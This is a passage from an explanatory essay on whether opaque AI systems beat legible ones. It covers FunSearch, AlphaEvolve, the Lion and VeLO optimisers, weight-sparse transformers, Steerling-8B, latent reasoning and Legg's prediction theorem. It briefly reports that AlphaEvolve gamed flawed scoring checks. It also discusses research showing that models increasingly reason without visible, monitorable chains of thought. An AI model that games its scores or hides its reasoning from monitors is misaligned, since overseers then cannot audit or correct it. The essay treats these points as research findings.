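FunSearch's other well-known result is less encouraging for legibility. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule called best fit puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. On one set of 100,000 random items, best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and FunSearch's program exceeded it by 0.03%. On four standard benchmarks, the excess was 4.9% to 6.1% for best fit and 2.5% to 5.3% for FunSearch.

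One of the programs is fairly easy to understand. It packs items of 20 to 100 units into bins that hold 150, and it uses an open bin only if the item would leave at most 7 units or more than 21. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the only open bin has 75 units left. The best-fit heuristic puts the item there, which leaves a gap of 15 that no later item can fill. FunSearch's program opens a new bin and saves the 75 units for an item that fits better.

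Another program, for a different distribution of item sizes, has only a few lines, but Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, could not explain it from the code. One line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score, for no obvious reason. To work out what the program does, they ran it on 50,000 items and compared its choices with those of a simpler rule, which they say is how they would have studied a black box. Roughly, the program fills a bin exactly if it can, otherwise uses a bin that would have more than about 20 units left, and otherwise opens a new one, though the number 20 appears nowhere in the code.

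Herrmann and Pallez then wrote their own rule with two thresholds. It puts an item in the tightest bin if the remaining gap would be small enough, otherwise in a bin that would still have plenty of room, and otherwise in a new one. With thresholds tuned for each distribution, which took minutes on a laptop, the rule beat the easier FunSearch program by 0.71% on average and the harder one by 0.12%. They acknowledge that knowing in advance that best fit could be beaten may have helped them.

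Anyone could read the harder program's procedure and print its trace, but a specialist couldn't find the reason behind the procedure by reading it. A clearer rule did slightly better, so the program's obscurity wasn't necessary for its performance.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can evolve whole files of hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples from a language model, where FunSearch needed millions. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists among AlphaEvolve's results better ways to multiply matrices of complex numbers and a new lower bound for a kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most and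 improved on several. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how engineers adapted it to speed up calculations on encrypted data.

The readability of AlphaEvolve's code depends largely on what its users ask for. Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for a good mathematical object within a time limit. They report that these programs are hard to interpret, although people can still study the resulting object. In another mode, they asked for one program that works for every problem size and showed AlphaEvolve its best solutions only for small sizes. This was harder but produced constructions that people and other AI systems could analyse. One construction inspired a paper by Terence Tao. For another, one AI system derived a proof and a second translated it into Lean.

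### Lion, an optimiser six lines long

An optimiser is the rule that updates a neural network's weights during training. For each weight, the computer calculates a gradient, which shows how the network's error would change if the weight increased slightly. The optimiser then uses the gradient to calculate how far to move the weight. People designed the most widely used optimisers, including AdamW, by hand.

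Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimizer without a language model. Their programs were lists of simple statements built from 45 mathematical functions. The search began with a population of 1,000 copies of the optimizer AdamW and scored each program by how well it trained a small network. In each cycle it picked two programs at random, copied the one with the better score, changed the copy by inserting, deleting or altering one statement, and dropped the oldest program. The project used about 3,000 days of computing on TPU v2 chips, Google's machine-learning hardware.

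The result, after some tidying, was Lion. At step *t*, for a weight *θ* with gradient *g*, it calculates

- *c<sub>t</sub>* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (1 − *β*<sub>1</sub>)*g<sub>t</sub>*
- *θ<sub>t</sub>* = *θ*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *η*(sign(*c<sub>t</sub>*) + *λθ*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)
- *m<sub>t</sub>* = *β*<sub>2</sub>*m*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (1 − *β*<sub>2</sub>)*g<sub>t</sub>*

Here *m* is the momentum, a running average of past gradients, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The term with *λ* pulls weights towards zero. By default *β*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and *β*<sub>2</sub> is 0.99.

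Suppose the momentum is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.3. Then *c* is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.3, or −0.012. Its sign is −1, so, ignoring the pull towards zero, the weight rises by exactly *η*. It would have risen by the same amount if *c* had been −12. The momentum falls only to about 0.017 and stays positive, so one unusual gradient can change the direction of a single step without erasing the record of earlier gradients.

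The program the search produced was much messier. It had 21 statements, including one that computed a cosine the program never used. Software removed the statements that had no effect. People then noticed that three of the remaining statements were a roundabout way of finding a number's sign: they squared the number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. They also dropped two functions after tests showed no loss of quality, which left six statements.

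Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the computation needed to pre-train others by up to a factor of five. It also needs less memory than AdamW. But Chen and colleagues found little or no advantage on some very large language and image datasets, or with small batches of training examples. Google uses Lion in the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

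According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the rule's abrupt jump between −1 and +1 can stop some models from settling on a solution, so other researchers have replaced the sign with a smoother function. The rule has few steps, which presumably made the problem easier to trace. A separate evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at updates based on the sign.

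### VeLO, an optimiser made of neural networks

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), also at Google, trained a neural network to do the optimiser's job. For each block of weights in the model being trained, one network takes in statistics such as average gradients and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a second, tiny network, which calculates the update for each weight in the block. Training this system on a wide variety of small training tasks took about 4,000 TPU-months, or about 40 times as many chip-days as Lion took, though the chips may have differed.

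On all 83 test tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam, the method on which AdamW is based, even though the researchers had tuned Adam's learning rate for each task and VeLO needed no tuning. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks. It did worse on tasks unlike the ones it had learned from, and it fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an outside evaluation, points out that users must also tell VeLO in advance how long training will last.

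Metz and colleagues call learned optimisers "often even more inscrutable" than hand-designed ones. They studied VeLO by observing its behaviour and found, for example, that its step sizes could differ by a factor of a million between parts of the same network. When it made language models unstable, they had no line of code to correct, so they added a pull towards zero, like Lion's, outside the optimiser.

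| | Lion | VeLO |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Six statements | Neural networks |
| General method | Evolutionary search over programs | Learning from many training tasks |
| Cost | About 3,000 TPU-days | About 4,000 TPU-months |
| Large language models | Matched or slightly beat a hand-designed rival at 7.5 billion weights | Lost to an untuned hand-designed rival at 8 billion weights |
| What a person can follow | The whole rule and the reason for any single update | The general recipe, but seldom the reason for an update |

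Both optimisers came from general methods and a lot of computation, but only Lion is readable. Comparing them doesn't show how readability affects performance, because the two teams used different tests and very different amounts of computation, and VeLO was designed to work without tuning, which is harder. People can also follow every update Lion makes and still not know exactly why it trains some networks better than AdamW does.

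### An opaque discoverer and a readable product

A critic could say that FunSearch only moves the opacity from the program to the language model that proposes it, since nobody can explain why the model proposes one program and not another. The model did matter to the result, because *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that the FunSearch team could not find the same admissible sets with a SAT solver or with random mutations. Someone who thinks the bitter lesson favors opaque AI can therefore count FunSearch as a success for an opaque system.

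A finished FunSearch program runs without the language model that helped write it, and people can read and test it without knowing where it came from. A company that wants a bin-packing rule needs to understand only the rule, though reading it reveals much less about what the language model itself might do. The search method doesn't have to be opaque either, since Lion came from random edits and a simple contest between programs.

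Evolved code is also often tangled, because the search selects for high scores and usually only weakly for clarity. By the end of the searches that led to Lion, about 70% of the statements in the programs had no effect, and Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that people have to simplify the result. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical constants, and about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. When they repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, they almost never got the same program, but the new programs typically scored about three-quarters as well. Many details of an evolved program are probably accidental, so a reader has to work out which ones matter.

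FunSearch's preference for short programs is a human choice, but it contains no knowledge of cap sets and applies equally well to other problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it also helps FunSearch handle very large cases. FunSearch's skeleton for cap sets and the decision to start the search for Lion from AdamW are closer to the built-in knowledge Sutton warns about. Chen and colleagues concede that their search favoured optimisers similar to familiar ones. VeLO also has some built-in knowledge, since its inputs include the running averages that Adam uses.

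The need for an automatic score is a more serious limit. FunSearch works best when a computer can score a program quickly and the score rewards small improvements. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints to give it. AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in its scores. For example, if a scoring program checks that a function is positive only at sample points, the search may find a function that is negative between them.

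However, an automatic score isn't always enough for a search to find a readable program. A computer can easily score how well a program predicts the next word of a text, and developers train language models using this score, but no search has yet found a short, readable program that predicts nearly as well as a large network.

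## Learned models that differ in how readable they are

Without such a program, anyone who wants a language model to be both readable and capable has to make the network itself easier to read. Several teams have tried. Their readable models and the opaque models they compare them with all learn from data, so the comparisons come close to isolating how much capability or computation developers give up for legibility. So far that amount has ranged from very little to a factor of about 1,000, depending heavily on how much of the model people want to read.

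### Readable models for tables of data

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She dismisses as fictional a chart depicting such a conflict from DARPA, the agency behind the speech competition. She says that a smooth trade-off is unusual when the data have meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a borrower's debts, and that belief in it has stopped many researchers from trying to build a readable model. But she allows that some high-stakes decisions might need a complete black box.

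A generalised additive model is one kind of readable learned model. It learns a separate curve *f* for each column of a table and adds up the results:

score = *c* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + …

Suppose a lender's model gives a borrower −0.8 for two late payments, +0.3 for a low debt ratio and +0.6 for ten years in the same job. Leaving out the constant *c*, the total is +0.1, and anyone can see that the late payments almost cancelled out the other two factors. But the basic model can't represent combinations, such as a debt ratio that matters only when the borrower's income is unstable. If such combinations are important, the model will be less accurate than one that can use them.

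One of its main rivals is boosted trees, a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), boosted trees generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data, though they are harder to interpret than a single tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most algorithms have similar accuracy on such data.

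Newer results weaken that claim a little. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained on many tables, which can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports a mean accuracy of about 85–88% for these models and 83–86% for boosted trees. A difference of two to four points would mean 200 to 400 more correct decisions in every 10,000. Both kinds of model are hard to read, so these figures don't show how much accuracy would be lost by using an additive model instead. But they suggest that the choice of algorithm matters more than it seemed to in 2021.

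Rudin and her co-authors also argue that benchmarks can overstate how well opaque models work in practice. Real records contain mistakes, and people make worse decisions when messy data go into a complicated model they can't follow. A clerk who can see how much each factor contributes to a score might notice that somebody typed 12 late payments instead of 1.

A developer can also use an opaque model to produce a readable one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a large network that takes in a new table and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. As with FunSearch, people can read the output without understanding the network that produced it.

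### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

Text has no columns with obvious meanings, so a readable language model needs other readable parts. In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, and the network seems to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to discourage superposition by allowing each neuron only a few connections. They trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

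Each step of training works like this:

1. The optimiser updates the weights in the usual way.
2. The program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.
3. The next step starts from the weights that remain. A weight at zero can return if its next update is large enough.

The limit starts loose and tightens over the first half of training. The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close text that opened with a double one.

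For each task, a program then looked for the smallest set of neurons and connections, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Gao and colleagues checked that this short explanation of the model's answer was the real one. Deleting a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, while deleting everything else left performance intact.

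They also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model had to predict whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. It estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 20 words or symbols give an average of 0.1, but among 200 they give only 0.01, so a long enough list should cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Unlike with KataGo, where the attack came first, the researchers worked out this attack from the mechanism.

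These are still very simple tasks. The team explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit would probably have been hard to find without knowing the task in advance, because its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation a person could understand, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

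### Why sparse models cost so much computation

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. Much of the difference arises because the fastest circuits in a graphics processor multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. A program has to either use most of the fast multiplications on zeros or rely on the slower circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the fast circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

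Sparse models could become somewhat more efficient. For example, many of their neurons stop doing anything during training, and better methods might prevent this. But Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this type ever to be as efficient as dense ones, because even a chip designed for them would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

This is the best evidence so far that opaque models beat legible ones. The rule "keep the largest weights" contains no knowledge of Python or quotation marks, so hand-coded knowledge can't explain why the sparse models do worse. They do badly by Sutton's other standard, how well a method uses cheap computation. A legible design can therefore lose for a reason closely related to the bitter lesson, even without built-in human knowledge.

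A larger network can ease this trade-off. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. But if the network grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, circuits get smaller and predictions improve. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest language models have many thousands of times as many.

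The team therefore proposes using sparse models to study ordinary ones, not to replace them. One method is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with a translator between the two at each layer. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. If this worked on a larger scale, the developer would pay for the sparse model during research, while customers would keep using the cheaper ordinary one.

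### Steerling-8B and its concept module

Guide Labs builds interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they can compete. For Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, it chose a much less demanding kind of legibility, making the last step readable and leaving most of the network as it was.

In an ordinary language model, the transformer turns the text into a list of numbers *h*, and a final layer converts *h* into a score for every possible word. Steerling has a concept module between the two, which splits *h* into three parts:

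*h* = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as *h*. The labelled part is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly the model detects the concept. The unlabelled part works the same way, but the model learns its concepts without labels. The remainder is the rest of *h*. Since the final layer only multiplies and adds, each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

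For example, the word "goal" might get +3.0 from a football concept, +0.8 from a journalism concept, +1.1 from unlabelled concepts and −0.2 from the remainder. The total is 4.7, and the football concept contributes the most. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts at a time.

The equation guarantees very little by itself. Anyone can split a list of numbers into two arbitrary parts and call the difference a remainder. If the concepts captured nothing, the sum would still be exact and the remainder would do all the work. The legibility has to come from training, which pursues four goals at once:

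- **Language:** predict missing words. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks within blocks of 64 words or word fragments instead of always writing from left to right.
- **Concepts:** detect the labelled concepts in each passage. The labels apply to whole passages, so the program combines its estimates for single words into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If three words get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined figure is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.64.
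- **Reconstruction:** make the unlabelled concepts account for what the labelled ones miss, so that the remainder shrinks.
- **Independence:** keep the labelled and unlabelled parts from carrying the same information.

The training program also drops the remainder at random, which discourages the model from relying on it.

### Where the 33,732 concepts came from

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' paper on Steerling, explains how the company built its library of concepts. A language model read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags, such as "video games" or "informative", of which about 14 million were distinct. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. A language model then discarded the incoherent clusters and named the rest, and the company merged near-duplicates. Only about 126 of the final 33,732 labels, for things like tone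 and references to demographic groups, came from lists people had fixed in advance. A smaller network then labelled the whole training text.

A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs tested the concepts on people. It showed them lists of words unusually common in passages with a given label. In 55% of responses, people recognised a clear concept, and in 17% they called the list incoherent or noisy. In a blind test on 34 concepts, raters scored how well names fit. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. The names are therefore mostly good, although the concepts themselves are not always clear.

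People chose what the library's tags should cover, including a passage's topic, purpose and style, so a follower of Sutton could object that the library builds human knowledge into the model. But the library contains names for ideas and almost nothing about how they work. The model still has to learn from the text what follows from a passage being about football. In that respect the labels resemble the category names in ImageNet more than SIFT, which specified what a vision program should calculate. The model also has 101,196 unlabelled concepts for ideas that the library lacks. Raising that number by two-thirds brought no measurable gain in small-scale tests.

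The library's fixed size might also conflict with the bitter lesson. More computation doesn't add concepts to the library unless Guide Labs repeats the whole process, which it could presumably do, since the process is largely automatic.

### How much the concept module costs

To measure how much the module reduces performance, Guide Labs trained models with and without it. It did this for both language models that write from left to right and ones that fill in blanks, as Steerling does. At each of several computing budgets, it trained models of different sizes and gave the smaller ones more text, so that all used about the same amount of computation. It then calculated how the lowest achievable loss, or prediction error, fell as the budget grew.

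For the left-to-right models, loss was proportional to *C*<sup>−0.060</sup> without the module and *C*<sup>−0.070</sup> with it, where *C* is computation. A thousandfold increase in computation would cut the loss by about 34% without the module and 38% with it. Taken literally, these exponents mean the readable models improve faster and would eventually have the lower loss.

According to Guide Labs, the readable models' curve looks steeper because the small ones had a handicap that mostly disappeared as the models grew. The library is the same size in every model, so the module made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest one but only 4% in Steerling. The company concludes that legibility brings a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

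The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The company says its tests cover three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets in its appendix run from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a factor of 50. Models with and without the module can be compared over only about a tenfold range. Steerling took 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly 700 times as many as the largest matched pair, and has no opaque counterpart. Extrapolating the curve from the small readable models gives a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and its actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. The results are good evidence against a penalty that grows quickly, but a slowly growing one could easily have gone undetected.

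Guide Labs also compared Steerling with other open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | Seven benchmarks, before instruction training | Six benchmarks, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not tested |
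| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling was about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, and 26% below afterwards. The other models differ from Steerling in their data, design and training as well as in legibility, so neither gap measures how much legibility alone lowers performance. Some of Steerling's weakness also came from ordinary mistakes. Guide Labs hid too much of the text late in the main training run, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped to 29.8%. Corrected training on another 150 billion words and word fragments raised the score to 46.4%. The comparison shows that a model of this design can be useful, but all the models Steerling was compared with are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

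### What people can and can't read in Steerling

According to Guide Labs, concepts account for about 88% of Steerling's word scores before instruction training, measured by the size of the contributions, and the remainder supplies the other 12%. The 88% includes unlabelled as well as labelled concepts, so people can immediately read only part of it. Guide Labs tried a version without the remainder, but kept the remainder because the loss of capability was too large. The remainder can carry what the concepts can't express, which seems to be part of the reason the module reduces capability so little.

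Even a labelled contribution shows only which topic affected the output, not how the model reasoned. If Steerling gets a sum wrong, a developer may learn that an arithmetic concept raised the score of the wrong digit, but not which step went wrong. The transformer that calculated *h* is as hard to read as any other. Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

Developers can also use the concepts to control the model, by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal numbers as it writes. This method scored 1.15 after the corrected training, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how strongly the concept appears with how well the text reads. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on an earlier version. Adding the direction made the concept appear more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text.

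### Reasoning in words and reasoning in hidden states

Researchers have also begun to compare models that reason in words with models that reason in neuralese, using their hidden states (internal numbers) instead.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 called Coconut, which feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. Coconut did worse than the same model reasoning in words on a set of school maths problems, solving 34% compared with 43%, but better on logic puzzles that required planning, solving 97% compared with 78%. Coconut took far fewer steps, so the two methods did not use equal computation. It also learned partly from written solutions.

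Looped models pass each word through the same layers several times before writing the next one, so they do more hidden computation per word but still write in ordinary language. In tests reported by its developers, Ouro, a family of looped models with up to 2.6 billion weights, matched conventional models of up to 12 billion. But running 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much computation as running 10.4 billion once. At equal computation, most of the advantage disappears, leaving a saving in memory.

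*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines whether more loops make the written reasoning of Ouro, a looped model, less revealing. Across 32 comparisons between four loops and eight, changes in how much the reasoning revealed did not correlate significantly with changes in its length or in the model's pass rate. A developer who tracked only length and pass rate could therefore miss a loss of legibility.

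Ordinary models are becoming less readable too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The change did not require replacing a legible design with an opaque one, because models need to write down fewer steps as they improve.

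Models may be able to answer without writing out their reasoning simply because of better pretraining, which also appears to increase their general ability. But skipping the written reasoning does save computation. If a model can answer in one word, making it write 500 words of reasoning first takes about 500 times as many steps. A company might accept the extra computation for an important decision but not for every request.

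*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that readable reasoning is a matter of luck, and lists hidden reasoning as one of several threats to it. Losing that readability would matter in practice. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drawing partly on interviews with 25 experts, write that safety increasingly depends on people being able to audit AI systems before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

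### Turning a legibility cost into a delay

Whether a legible model loses to an opaque rival because it needs more computation depends on how much more it needs. If the price of computation halves every two years, the round figure used earlier for Sutton's argument, a model that needs *k* times as much computation as its rival will cost what the rival costs today in 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) years.

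| Computation needed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 4% more | About 6 weeks |
| Twice as much | 2 years |
| 100 times as much | About 13 years |
| 1,000 times as much | About 20 years |

The last two rows give the range for the sparse transformers. The first row would apply to Steerling if its only overhead were the 4% of its weights that belong to the module. The real overhead is probably higher, because Steerling is trained for three goals besides predicting text, but the matched runs were too small to show how much higher.

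A company could easily accept a six-week delay, especially if understanding the model helped its engineers improve it, as Potts and Goodfire expect, but hardly any company would accept a 13-year delay. It is therefore reasonable to say that opaque language models beat those that people can read down to single connections, at least with current methods and chips. "Opaque beats legible" is a poor description of many models for tabular data, and the question is still open for models like Steerling.

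The results for language models fit a narrower claim, that legibility reduces efficiency more the further it extends into a model's computation. Guide Labs kept the loss small by labelling only the transformer's output, while OpenAI's team gave up a lot of efficiency to explain small circuits almost completely. But the two teams used different models, data and measures of legibility. A proper test would be to make the same model readable to several depths, with the same budget each time.

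Better training methods might also make deep legibility easier to achieve. They would help less if Gao and colleagues' pessimistic suggestion is right and capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

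## Whether competence in a complex world forces a system to be illegible

The opaque reading has a good defence if capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. The world contains an enormous number of facts and exceptions. A system that copes well with the world has to hold much of that detail in some form, and nobody can take in so much. On this view, opaque systems keep winning because they hold more of this detail, which is also what makes them opaque. Sutton's remark that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" fits this view well.

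### Legg's theorem about prediction

This defence has some mathematics behind it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. "01" repeated a million times has very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount.

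Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how complex a program has to be in order to predict well. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind.) His predictors see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gave the predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and still proved that

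if *p* learns every computable sequence of complexity *n* or less, then *K(p)* > *n* − *c*

where *K(p)* is the complexity of the predictor *p* and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *p* or *n*. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor *p*. Ask for its first guess and write down the opposite digit. Show *p* that digit, ask for its next guess, write down the opposite again, and carry on forever.
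2. *p* gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence.
3. A program that prints the sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most *K(p)* + *c*.
4. If *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must be more complex than *n*. So *K(p)* + *c* is greater than *n*.

For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit it saw. It gets every digit of 101010… wrong, even though the sequence is easy to continue. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same method would produce another sequence that it gets wrong every time. Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* can be enough, so the complexity required is about *n*.

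A second result is that once *n* passes a certain level, which Legg puts at around 1,000, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to *n*. He concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, but a useful predictor may need to learn only some of them. A simple program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever, even though the sequence is far more complex than the program. The proof also uses a sequence constructed to defeat one particular predictor. KataGo faced an opponent of that kind, but weather forecasting involves no such opponent.

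The sequences that require complex predictors take a huge amount of computation to generate. Legg showed that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose *n*th digit some program can produce in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. This predictor runs every program up to a certain length and copies the output of one that has matched the sequence so far. Hibbard points out in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that when *n* is above 400, 2<sup>*n*</sup> exceeds the estimated 10<sup>120</sup> operations the universe has performed. So a short predictor exists for anything our universe can generate, but it would be far too slow to run.

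This suggests that practical systems need a lot of stored knowledge because working everything out from scratch would take too long. Legg adds that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, since reversing a guess takes almost no time. A powerful predictor therefore has to be long or slow. But a slow program can still have a readable procedure, as minimax does.

Something can have high Kolmogorov complexity and still be easy to read. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and it doesn't measure how well the object's contents are organised. A telephone directory that lists random ten-digit numbers for a million people has a complexity of more than 30 million bits, but anyone can look up a number in it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a separate measure, which covers the structure that an observer with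 limited computing power can extract from data and leaves out the data's randomness.

The theorem also does not account for the reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) judges explanations partly by how short they are, but concedes that standard measures of complexity are a poor model of people because they assume a reader with unlimited computing power. People can make up for some of their limits with indexes, experiments, colleagues and other programs.

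### Short algorithms that learn long lists of facts

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AI, doubts that a developer could understand a system by understanding the learning algorithm that produced it, even if that algorithm is short. He thinks somebody could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn, modify itself and eventually look like noise.

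Wyeth uses Legg's theorem to explain why the simplicity of the transformer's training algorithm is little help. People mostly care about how well the finished language model learns from the text in its prompt, and that model is very complicated. He also cites the bitter lesson, arguing that large networks become very complicated as they learn.

His other main argument is about compression. A program can use a pattern in a file to shorten the file, so a file that no program can shorten has no patterns left and looks random. If understanding is a form of compression, a system that has understood a great deal might look like noise from the outside.

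Wyeth calls the post "intuitive speculation", and real networks are far from fully compressed. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in their AI Frontiers essay that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. How random something looks also depends on the reader's tools. A compressed copy of a novel looks like noise, but software can restore the text. Interpretability researchers are trying to build something similar for networks, and Wyeth's argument doesn't show that they will fail. He is more convincing when he says that a short starting algorithm may not make the resulting system any safer.

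In the comments on Wyeth's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes presented the problem as a dilemma. He was puzzled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, seemed to want an alternative to inscrutable neural networks. Byrnes asked whether the source code of this alternative would contain facts such as "tyres are usually black".

If the code would contain the fact about tyres, programmers would also have to write down its exceptions and everything else the system needs to know. The code would then become at least as hard to follow as Cyc. Otherwise, the code must define a learning algorithm that can discover the fact. That algorithm might be short and readable, but so was the one used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and Yudkowsky still counts GPT-3 as inscrutable.

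The dilemma is a good argument against hoping for a short, readable program that already contains the world's facts. But Byrnes himself allows that a learning process could be more legible. A system might learn about tyres from data and store the result where people can find and check it, much as a learned credit score stores the effect of a late payment.

### Whether matrices are to blame

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by a writer who uses the name 1a3orn, argues that any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to read at first, whatever its design, because people can write about anything that exists, might exist or could not exist. 1a3orn thinks matrices, the grids of numbers in which networks store their weights, are the most readable known option for a large network. A computer does the calculations in a fixed order and can display every weight, whereas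 neurons in a brain fire at different times and researchers struggle to measure even one connection.

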